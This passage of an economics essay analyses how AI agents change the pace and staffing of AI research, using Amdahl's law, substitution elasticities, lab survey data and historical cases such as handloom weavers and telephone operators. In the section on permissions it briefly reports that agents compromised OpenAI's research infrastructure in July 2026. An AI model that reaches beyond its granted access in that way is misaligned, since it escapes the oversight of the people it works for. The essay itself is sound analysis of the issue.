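
Code review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, is the most obvious candidate for rebuilding. If a person must read every change, a team that makes 100 changes a day, each taking 15 minutes to read, has 25 hours of daily review, or enough for about three full-time reviewers. If agents raise the number of changes to 1,000 a day, the team would need about 31 reviewers. It could instead have people read only the riskiest 5%, which would take 12.5 hours a day. But the team would first have to sort changes reliably by risk, write tests it trusts for the other 95%, and make sure it can quickly undo a mistake.

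Permissions are harder to redesign safely. Companies usually give employees access to whatever their jobs might require, and rely on their judgment and fear of being fired to prevent misuse. An agent that uses a researcher's account may reach everything the researcher can. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 showed how serious this risk is. A laboratory can give each agent narrow access that ends with its task, but then someone has to decide what every task requires. If the access is too narrow, the agent stops and waits for a person.

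Laboratories need a new system for sharing computing capacity among experiments. Researchers can share a limited number of chips partly because they spend much of the day reading, thinking and talking, just as a group of machines could share a small motor. Agents can request far more experiments, and can do so all night. A laboratory therefore has to set budgets for agents, rank their requests and stop failing experiments automatically, or buy many more chips. Experiments can cost several times as much as the agents that request them, so how a laboratory handles these requests greatly affects its total costs.

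Agents also need better shared records. A researcher can ask the person who abandoned a dataset why they did so, but an agent can't search for a reason that nobody wrote down. Laboratories face a version of AT&T's numbering problem, because the information exists but not in a form the machine can use. Researchers would have to record their failed experiments and the reasons for their choices, which takes time away from their own work and often benefits another team.

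These changes depend on each other, as AT&T's did. An agent with excellent records but no permission to start an experiment still has to wait for a person. If it can start experiments but the records are poor, it may waste chip time on ideas that have already failed. A laboratory that makes only one of the changes could see little benefit and wrongly blame its agents.

The rebuilding should still take far less time than it did in factories. Most of it is writing software and changing rules, agents can do part of the work, and a team can try a new arrangement for a week and go back if it fails. OpenAI needed only two weeks to tighten its controls enough to resume the training it had paused in July. Designing a new system of permissions for a whole company is a much bigger job. A reasonable guess for the full set of changes is several months to a few years, but none of the historical cases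 is close enough to support a firmer estimate.

Until a laboratory reorganizes its work around agents, using them heavily may have little effect on the pace of research. Electric motors made up more than half of factory power capacity in 1919, but output per hour had grown no faster over the preceding decade than before it. If agents do a large share of a laboratory's work today and its research has hardly sped up, the agents may have reached their limits, or the laboratory may have added them without changing how its work is organized.

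## Tasks that still need people

Once a laboratory has reorganized its work around agents, its pace depends on the work that agents still can't do. A *bottleneck task* is one that nobody has automated and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up programs by splitting them among many processors. If a share s of the work comes to take no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs

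1/(1 − s)

times as fast. If a project takes 100 hours and agents can do 80 of them instantly, 20 hours remain, so the laboratory can work at most 5 times as fast. The limit is 10 times if agents do 90% of the work and 100 times if they do 99%.

Automating most of a project makes the remaining human work more valuable. Before the laboratory had agents, cutting those last 20 hours to 18 would have shortened the 100-hour project by 2%. With agents doing the other 80 hours of work, the same saving shortens it by 10%. The laboratory can keep all of its researchers busy if it wants five times as many projects, but it needs only a fifth of them if it wants the same number. Farms that kept a team of horses just for weeding had no such extra work for them, because the number of rows to weed was limited.

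### When machine work can make up for human work

Amdahl's limit assumes that every project needs its 20 hours of human work whatever else the laboratory does. In practice, a laboratory can often use more of one input to save on another. It might run fifty versions of an experiment instead of having someone think hard about which one to run. The formulas given earlier for elasticities of 0.5 and 2 describe such trade-offs, and both are cases of the constant-elasticity production function,

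Y = [bM^ρ + (1 − b)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

M and H are again machine and human work, Y is output, b is the weight on machine work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes M^b × H^(1 − b). The table gives both inputs equal weight and keeps human work at one unit while machine work grows. The "value" columns show how much output rises per unit of extra human work.

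| Machine work | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Value of human work, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | Value of human work, elasticity 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 4.33 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 30.25 | 2.75 |

Human work becomes more valuable in both cases, even though output depends far less on people when the elasticity is 2. At that elasticity, a laboratory with 100 units of machine work would lose only 17% of its output if it dismissed everyone, but it would still gain by keeping them if that output was worth more than their pay.

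In this function, H stands for work that only people do, so plentiful machine work does not by itself make human labor worthless. People are no longer needed when machines start doing that work too.

The elasticity also affects how much agents can raise research output. If agents instantly do 80% of researchers' former work, and the researchers spend all their time on the rest, output can rise at most 5-fold when the elasticity is zero, as in Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 25-fold, because abundant machine work partly makes up for scarce human work. At 1 or above, there is no limit.

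### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known example of a job that grew after machines took over part of it. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and about 400,000 in 2010. James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) reports that the average city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and other services.

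Multiplying these figures gives about 7% fewer tellers in cities, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from roughly half a million in 1980 to somewhat more around 2010. Cash machines don't account for all the new branches, because states and then Congress had also relaxed the rules on where banks could open them.

The growth ended when customers started banking on their phones, and by 2023 the country had only about 350,000 tellers. Most of the work tellers still did depended on customers visiting a branch, so when phones gave customers less reason to visit, that work shrank without phones taking over each task. Human code review could decline in a similar way. It is valuable now because people have to approve the large amount of code that agents write, but it would lose that value if laboratories found another way to make sure the code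 was safe to use.

### Chess

In chess, people remained useful partners for machines that could already beat them, but only for a while. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006, a program running on an ordinary computer beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, leaving little doubt that machines were ahead.

Teams of people and computers could still beat computers alone at chess. In 1998, Kasparov played an early match in which both players consulted a computer. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, computers and teams of both. Two American amateurs using three computers won the first one, against grandmasters who also used computers. People and programs made different mistakes, and a good team knew when to distrust its program, which lines to examine further and what to do when two programs disagreed.

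This period has no exact end date. Teams still did well in freestyle play in 2014, but by the late 2010s programs were so strong that people could rarely improve on their moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly every game is now a draw. People could therefore still add something for one or two decades after machines took the lead. However, the evidence comes from a few tournaments, and some teams may have won partly through better hardware or more preparation.

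Professional chess players still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play, but a laboratory's customers have no such reason to care who ran an experiment.

### Weak links and O-rings

Two recent economic models explain why a few remaining human tasks can matter so much. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat the economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the tasks with the lowest productivity, which they call weak links, limit output. Machines improve much faster than people, so the main benefit of automating a task is that its productivity starts to grow at the machines' rate. Their model also automates the production of new ideas, but it still predicts that the resulting acceleration in growth will raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because the tasks that people still do hold back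 the rest of the economy.

These numbers describe the whole American economy, and Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to that economy's past. An AI laboratory doesn't need to harvest crops or lift patients, so it probably has fewer weak links. Those weak links would also disappear sooner if AI took over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

*O-Ring Automation*, by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, models a single worker's job. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of a product in the model is found by multiplying together the quality of every task, so one badly done task reduces the value of the rest. Workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend more time on the others.

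Suppose a researcher has four days for a project with four tasks. The quality of each task is the square root of the number of days spent on it, and the project's value is the product of the four qualities. With one day for each task, every quality is 1, and so is the project's value. An AI system then takes over two tasks and does them at a quality of 0.8, worse than the researcher did. But the researcher now has two days for each of the other tasks and does them at a quality of 1.41, so the project's value rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.41 × 1.41, or 1.28.

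In this example, handing one task to the AI raises the project's value once the AI's quality passes 0.65. The threshold is 0.77 for the second task and 1 for the third. It rises to 2 for the fourth, because by then the researcher is spending all four days on that task. The last human task is therefore the hardest to automate, although a laboratory might accept a somewhat worse project to save the researcher's pay.

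Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts that just add up the automatable tasks in a job overstate job losses. They also find that a company may need to automate several tasks at once before it gains anything, as AT&T did with its exchanges. But workers gain only while they still have a task to concentrate on. If the AI's quality on every task rose steadily from 0.5 to 3, the researcher in the example would become more and more valuable until the AI could also do the last task well enough, and would then have no work left.

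How quickly that happens depends on what kind of progress AI makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that gets more AI research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. In its model, research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If people-only tasks make up 20% of the work, greater efficiency alone moves the laboratory closer to the fivefold speedup limit set by Amdahl's law. If new capabilities halve that share to 10%, the limit rises to tenfold.

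A similar limit applies to the algorithms that AI is helping to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If each part uses half the computing power, making one a hundred times as efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI could improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

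### What eight times as much code implies

Writing code is the task closest to no longer being a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic elsewhere gives the comparison period as 2021–2025 or as 2024, but the difference matters little because code per engineer was flat until 2025. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

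Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this represents. Kwa's simplest model combines code and everything else a researcher does with an elasticity of 1. If code output rises by a factor of M, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, research output rises by

U = M^β.

Kwa takes β to be about one half, so U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

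Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, but its exact value matters little. Kwa calculates what an eightfold rise in code output would have required at different elasticities.

| Elasticity | Speed of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent on code | Research output, compared with before AI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
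| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code and other work are strong complements, researchers have little use for extra code and shift much of their time to other work as coding gets faster. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend most of their time on code, so a much smaller speedup is enough. In both cases, research output rises by a little under three times.

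The calculation also suggests that the other tasks are not a rigid bottleneck. If the elasticity were zero, code would be useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and researchers would write at most twice as much of it, however fast coding became. Kwa thinks that coding is less than 23 times as fast as it was and that people at Anthropic still spend more than 17% of their time on it. Together, these estimates imply an elasticity of at least 0.5.

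This step relies on researchers writing only code worth their time. But METR staff now generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. If much of Anthropic's new code is like this, thinking and planning could be as much of a bottleneck as before.

Kwa makes some allowance for this. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, completed changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when developers could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83 lowers the estimate to roughly 2.

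Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the new code. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise in code becomes 2.7-fold, and the estimated rise in research output falls from a factor of 2.83 to 1.6. Making non-coding work 1.3 times as fast would instead raise the simple estimate to 3.22. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

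A 2.83-fold rise in researchers' output would speed up AI progress by less than that, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stayed the same, progress would be 1.77 times as fast, not far from METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled. By the same rule, researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much for the pace to double.

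### Whose judgment is better

As agents take over more of the coding and experiments, people are left mostly with judgment work, such as choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end. Anthropic says these are the areas where people still have an advantage. Its models are already far ahead when someone else has set a clear goal. In one recurring test, a model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

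Claude can also do well with less guidance. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so someone still had to judge its value.

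Anthropic's most direct evidence on judgment comes from 129 real research sessions between January and March 2026. In each, the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave its models only the work up to the detour and had them suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. By that judgment, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, suggested the better step 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

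This is good evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers. Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, over two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be weak for it to beat them more than half the time overall. Nobody has measured what share are weak. The 64% figure also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points because it comes from only 129 cases.

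The results suggest that researchers and models could work well together, as people and computers did on the chess teams. A researcher who asked the model for a second opinion would gain a lot in the weak moments, if they could tell when to take its advice. Whether the partnership stays useful depends on how quickly models improve in the strong moments, and Anthropic has not published a trend for those.

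Interviews at OpenAI give less precise evidence about who supplies the ideas. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, and that Codex helped generate key insights about the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Interviewees also criticized the agents' research judgment, but one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. These are recollections about a few ideas, and helping to generate an insight can mean anything from proposing it to running the experiment that revealed it. Still, if the accounts are right, people were the only source of important ideas for one model but not for its closely related successor.

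Anthropic argues that brilliant ideas may matter less than people think, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is probably how researchers spend most of their time, but a small share of decisions can still determine whether that time is useful. With Claude's help, Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become more valuable.

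Deciding which results to trust has also become more work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Computers can check a formal proof, but they have no comparable way to check whether an experimental result from a small model will hold for a large one.

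### Computing power as the other complement

Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model, and a laboratory has a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If experiments strongly complement research labor, millions of AI researchers would soon run out of computing to test their ideas.

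*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily research labor and computing power replace each other. It uses estimates of staff, wages, chip prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. If laboratories use much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes.

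Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which would make labor and computing power easy to substitute for each other. But AI models grew enormously over this period, so a useful experiment needed far more computing power. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

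A made-up laboratory shows how the same history can support both answers. Over some years, computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratory uses a hundred times as much of it per researcher. This looks like an elasticity of 2. But its largest model also takes a hundred times as much computing to train, so the laboratory can run only as many full-scale experiments per researcher as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. When measured in full-scale experiments, the elasticity appears to be zero.

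Total computing power is the better measure if runs a thousandth the size of the largest model reliably predict what happens at full scale. If important effects appear only in large models, the number of large experiments matters more.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing went to experiments implies a research-to-training ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. The first estimate also varies with the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, below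 the dividing line, with a different way of calculating chip prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A shortage of computing power can slow research without creating a need for people. Suppose agents could do every research task as well as people at a tenth of the cost, but a laboratory had only enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Progress might be slow, but the laboratory would have no reason to employ researchers. It might already have stopped hiring before agents got that good, since additional researchers would only have lengthened the queue for the same chips. The limit also rises as laboratories buy more chips. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labor stays the same.

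A shortage of chips can help researchers keep their jobs in one respect, because people don't need chips to think. A laboratory might leave people some tasks that agents would do more cheaply if chips were plentiful.

A chip shortage also makes good judgment more valuable. Suppose each experiment uses $20,000 of computing time. If one in ten of a researcher's experiments produces something useful, each useful result costs $200,000, compared with $300,000 for an agent that succeeds with one in fifteen. The researcher's better choices save $100,000 per useful result, which could easily cover the researcher's pay for the time spent choosing. If chips became ten times cheaper, the saving would fall to $10,000. If the agent learned to choose as well as the researcher, there would be no saving, however scarce the chips were.

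## Pay, retraining and reassignment of the people replaced

Researchers whose judgment is a bottleneck can expect high pay, because an extra hour of their work adds more than it used to. But high pay also creates a stronger incentive to automate that work. Britain's handloom weavers were once well paid for the same reason, but after a machine was developed for their work, they spent decades competing with it by accepting lower pay.

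### The handloom weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours, but people still wove the yarn into cloth on handlooms, usually at home. Cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. From 1793 to 1817, they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had stayed at 70% of a building laborer's, its level around 1770.

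William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. Its shuttle crossed the cloth an average of 35 times a minute over the working day, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. The power loom could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Another new machine prepared the yarn in advance, which allowed one woman with an assistant to run two looms.

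Allen calculated how fast a power loom had to be to match the cost of hand weaving. At the weavers' actual pay in 1800–17, a standard piece of cloth cost 300 pence, and a loom could match that at 33 shuttle crossings a minute. If the weavers had earned about half as much, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute. This 18% drop roughly doubles the required speed because many of a mill's costs per piece, including the yarn, were the same however fast its looms ran.

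Power looms didn't reach 70 crossings a minute until about 1820. By this estimate, if weavers had earned half as much, the crossover would have come nearly twenty years later. The delay could have been much longer, because Horrocks and others improved the loom while using it to make cloth. Allen suspects that without the weavers' high pay, nobody would have financed the extra development, and the power loom might never have appeared.

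The weavers' pay eventually fell. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts their weekly earnings at 240 pence in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 109,000 | 71% |
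| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

The takeover time was a little under 25 years, but about 3,000 hand weavers were still working in 1862, sixty years after Horrocks's patent. Low pay and growing demand both helped them survive. The figures imply that total cloth output nearly doubled between 1820 and 1832, so hand weavers had almost as much work as before even though their share of output had halved.

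The power loom can't have caused the whole fall in pay. Weavers' earnings had already fallen 59% by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had grown by 30% since 1806, which probably pushed pay down too.

Many handloom weavers stayed in the trade even though factory workers earned about a quarter more by 1820. Factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs that year and preferred women and children for them. Spinning was already mechanized, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to absorb the rest. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline after setting their own hours at home. They had worked about four days a week in the best years, but by the 1830s they reportedly worked six days of 14 to 16 hours, so their hourly pay fell even further than their weekly earnings.

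In the 1840s, linen weavers in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, still worked by hand for about a shilling (12 pence) a day, although power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen. Then famine and emigration shrank the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms. Allen sees this as a natural experiment on the effect of wages. Low wages were probably not the only obstacle, though, because the historian K. James found that adoption remained slow even after wages rose, while manufacturers adapted the looms to more kinds of work.

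### Whether researchers could compete on pay

Researchers could also try to keep their tasks by working for less. In the earlier formula for delegating a task, an agent is worth using when a + wr < pwt, which is the same as

a < w(pt − r).

The most a laboratory should pay for an attempt is therefore proportional to the researcher's hourly cost, w. For the three-hour task with half an hour of review and a 46% success rate, the limit is $264 when a researcher costs $300 an hour and $132 at $150 an hour. If the price of an attempt halves every year, researchers who accept half pay keep the task for one more year. To keep it for a second year, they would have to halve their pay again.

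Better agents have the same effect as cheaper ones. If the success rate rises from 46% to 79%, the limit for a researcher on half pay is $281, higher than before the pay cut.

A pay cut also makes the researcher's review time cheaper, which lowers the cost of using the agent. Agents' successes on METR's tests typically cost 3% of what a human would. At that rate, an attempt at the $900 task costs $27, and the researcher would have to take a 90% pay cut, to about $31 an hour, to compete.

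Unlike the weavers, few researchers would need to accept such a cut while other employers want to hire them. This would change if agents took over the same tasks at those employers too. Some researchers might stay despite low pay because they enjoy the work or want a say in how a company develops AI, much as some weavers valued their independence. But where agents do a task well and each attempt costs a few dollars, a laboratory would save little money even by using volunteers.

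The weavers' years of high pay are probably more relevant to laboratories than their years of low pay. Automatic spinning made weaving scarce and expensive, which made even a poor power loom worth using. If automated coding makes reviewers and experienced researchers scarce, a laboratory has more reason to use an agent that reviews code or chooses experiments, even if the agent is still quite bad at it. High pay for a bottleneck task can therefore help end the bottleneck sooner.

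### Telephone operators and hiring

AT&T took decades to convert its telephone network, but the change in any one exchange took minutes. After two or three years of preparation, workers cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected the automatic equipment.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses differences in when cities switched to automatic exchanges to study what happened to the operators. It focuses on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the telephone company usually converted everyone at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had automatic exchanges. Similar cities often converted at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, converted in 1939. Larger cities tended to convert earlier, so the comparisons adjust for population.

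Telephone operators were mostly young, white, American-born women. When a city converted to dial service, the number of such women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and didn't recover. About 2% of all the jobs held by this group disappeared.

AT&T might have been able to make most of this reduction without dismissing anyone, because up to 40% of operators left every year. If a company loses 40% of its staff each year and stops hiring, 22% are left after three years. It would need temporary operators until the day of the change, but few permanent operators would then lose their jobs.

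Incumbent operators still suffered. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, using family trees that genealogists had linked to census records to follow the women through marriages and name changes. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. Ten years later, operators from converted cities were less likely to still be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work tended to have lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce.

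A government survey from the time included 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back at the telephone company, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27, or about a third, had neither. Those who moved to other industries had often been unemployed first and often earned less than before. Turnover among operators averaged 40%, but many of those who left had stayed only briefly, so it did little to help these women. Telephone work was also one of the few jobs in which a woman could make a career, and those who had planned to do so lost the most.

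Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as young women in other cities, and the limited wage data show no sign that they earned less. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid jobs such as waitressing. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, so it depended on other employers wanting to hire young women.

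When a company can reduce the number of people in a job by leaving vacancies unfilled, it avoids the cost of dismissals and much of the opposition to them. How much this helps depends on turnover. If the company hires nobody, the number of people in the job halves in about 16 months at 40% annual turnover, but takes six and a half years to halve at 10%. If AI laboratories lose 10% of their researchers a year, a hiring freeze alone would replace them slowly, and a laboratory that wanted to go faster would have to dismiss researchers or give them other work.

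Fewer people may also enter a field that they expect AI to take over. If they stay away before agents can do the work, researchers become scarce and their pay rises, so the crossover comes sooner, as it did when Ulster's weavers emigrated.

### Retraining

Job training is another option for workers who are replaced. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.6 million periods of training in US government programs between 2012 and 2023. It compared the earnings of people who trained with those of similar people who received only help finding a job.

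Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but the gain was about 25% smaller than for workers from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily had gains 29% smaller than those who chose more general training. By the paper's estimate, workers in 25% to 40% of occupations could earn more by moving into more AI-intensive work.

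This is encouraging evidence that exposed workers can retrain, but people who sign up for training may be more determined than those who don't, and matching the two groups on their records can't fully correct for that. The programs mainly serve low-income people who have lost their jobs, and nearly all of the data predate useful AI agents. So these results are only weak evidence of what an AI researcher would earn after changing careers.

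Retraining can speed up replacement in one task and slow it in another. Weavers who couldn't find other work kept handloom weaving cheap. If they had been able to retrain, fewer would have accepted 75 pence a week, and manufacturers would have had more reason to buy power looms. But workers who retrain also add to the supply of labor for another task, which reduces the need for a machine to do it.

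### New work in the same laboratory

AI researchers can often change tasks without formal retraining or a new employer. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they were becoming managers of AI agents. One estimated that their work had shifted by at least 70% from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. Another expected to take responsibility for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

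At that time, most respondents still did the planning and design themselves, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. The study relied on volunteers whose answers were not anonymous, so it may exaggerate how enthusiastically staff had adopted Claude. They were also using much weaker models than today's. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a growing number of its researchers were running four or more agents at once, which suggests that the move into supervision has continued.

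Reassigning researchers can hide how much of their work has been replaced. Suppose 100 researchers spend half their time on coding and experiments and the other half on planning and review. Agents then take over all the coding and experiments, and the laboratory doubles its number of projects. All 100 researchers are still busy, now entirely with planning and review. Later, agents learn to do three-quarters of the planning and review. The laboratory would need four times as many projects to keep everyone busy, but it has only enough chips to double the number again, so it needs only 50 researchers.

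In this example, the number of staff doesn't change during the first round of automation, then halves in the second. Someone tracking only headcount would miss the first round of replacement and be surprised by the second. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI said in November that humans are "still central to AI development". That can be true while people lose one task after another, as long as they move to important tasks.

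Reassignment probably also speeds up automation. A researcher who expects to move to more interesting work has little reason to resist an AI agent, and may help set it up. Handloom weavers, who expected only poverty or a factory job, protested and petitioned Parliament. But some of Anthropic's staff doubted there would always be another task to move to, and one said it felt like coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job.

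Hours spent on each task and the number of junior people a laboratory hires would be more informative than total headcount. Hiring is likely to change before the number of experienced staff does, because a company can leave a vacancy unfilled without moving or dismissing anyone. In the converted cities, the loss of operator jobs was greatest for the youngest women. The telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but they wanted people with more training and experience because this work was more complex.

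### Where future supervisors would learn

Laboratories could face a similar problem if agents take over the tasks on which junior researchers learn. Anthropic calls part of this the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to check Claude's work, but may lose them by leaving the coding to Claude. One security engineer needed experience to recognize the danger in a proposal from Claude, which the engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented but inexperienced engineer might suggest.

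Some staff said they used to learn how a system worked by reading its code and documents while looking for a fault, but learned less this way now that Claude took them straight to the fault. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Others weren't worried about losing skills they no longer used, and a few did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice. The study reported these impressions but didn't test anyone's skills.

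When researchers lose skill, agents can become either more or less useful. Suppose researchers are out of practice, so the three-hour task would now take them four hours by hand. If they can still review an agent's attempt in half an hour, the most the laboratory should pay for an attempt rises from $264 to $402, and it has even less reason to give the task back to people. But if review also slows to an hour, the limit falls to $252, which makes agents less useful than before.

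A shortage of supervisors could take years to appear. Suppose a laboratory has 100 good supervisors, 10% of them leave each year, and it takes five years of hands-on work to train a replacement. If the laboratory stops hiring juniors today, those already in training can fill the gaps for five years. After that nobody replaces the people who leave, and by year ten only 59 supervisors remain. A laboratory that expects agents to supervise themselves within five years would see no reason to keep training people. If it were wrong, it would need another five years to train new supervisors.

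Competition between laboratories makes this worse. A company that pays for five years of training may lose the researcher to a rival as soon as the training ends, so each company has an incentive to hire experienced people and leave the training to others. As a result, the companies could train too few supervisors even if they all expect to need more.

Future supervisors may not need all the skills of current ones. Anthropic's staff compared agents with high-level programming languages, which freed most programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. Most no longer understand memory well, and this rarely matters. But compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, are so reliable that programmers hardly ever check their output, while agents still fail at many of the tasks that researchers give them. Until agents are much more reliable, someone has to be able to tell good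 work from bad, and juniors may need to do some tasks themselves to learn how, even when an agent would cost less.

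## Rules and choices that keep people after machines are cheaper

A laboratory chooses to keep people past the crossover when it gives junior researchers work an agent could do for less. Other employers have kept people this way for decades, usually because a union, a law or nervous customers left them little choice. Railway firemen and lift operators are two of the clearest cases.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

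On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 American railways signed a national agreement with the firemen's union to put a fireman on most diesels with more than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels. Few diesels were running then, so the promise cost little. By 1960 diesels had replaced almost all steam locomotives, and the railways were still paying tens of thousands of firemen.

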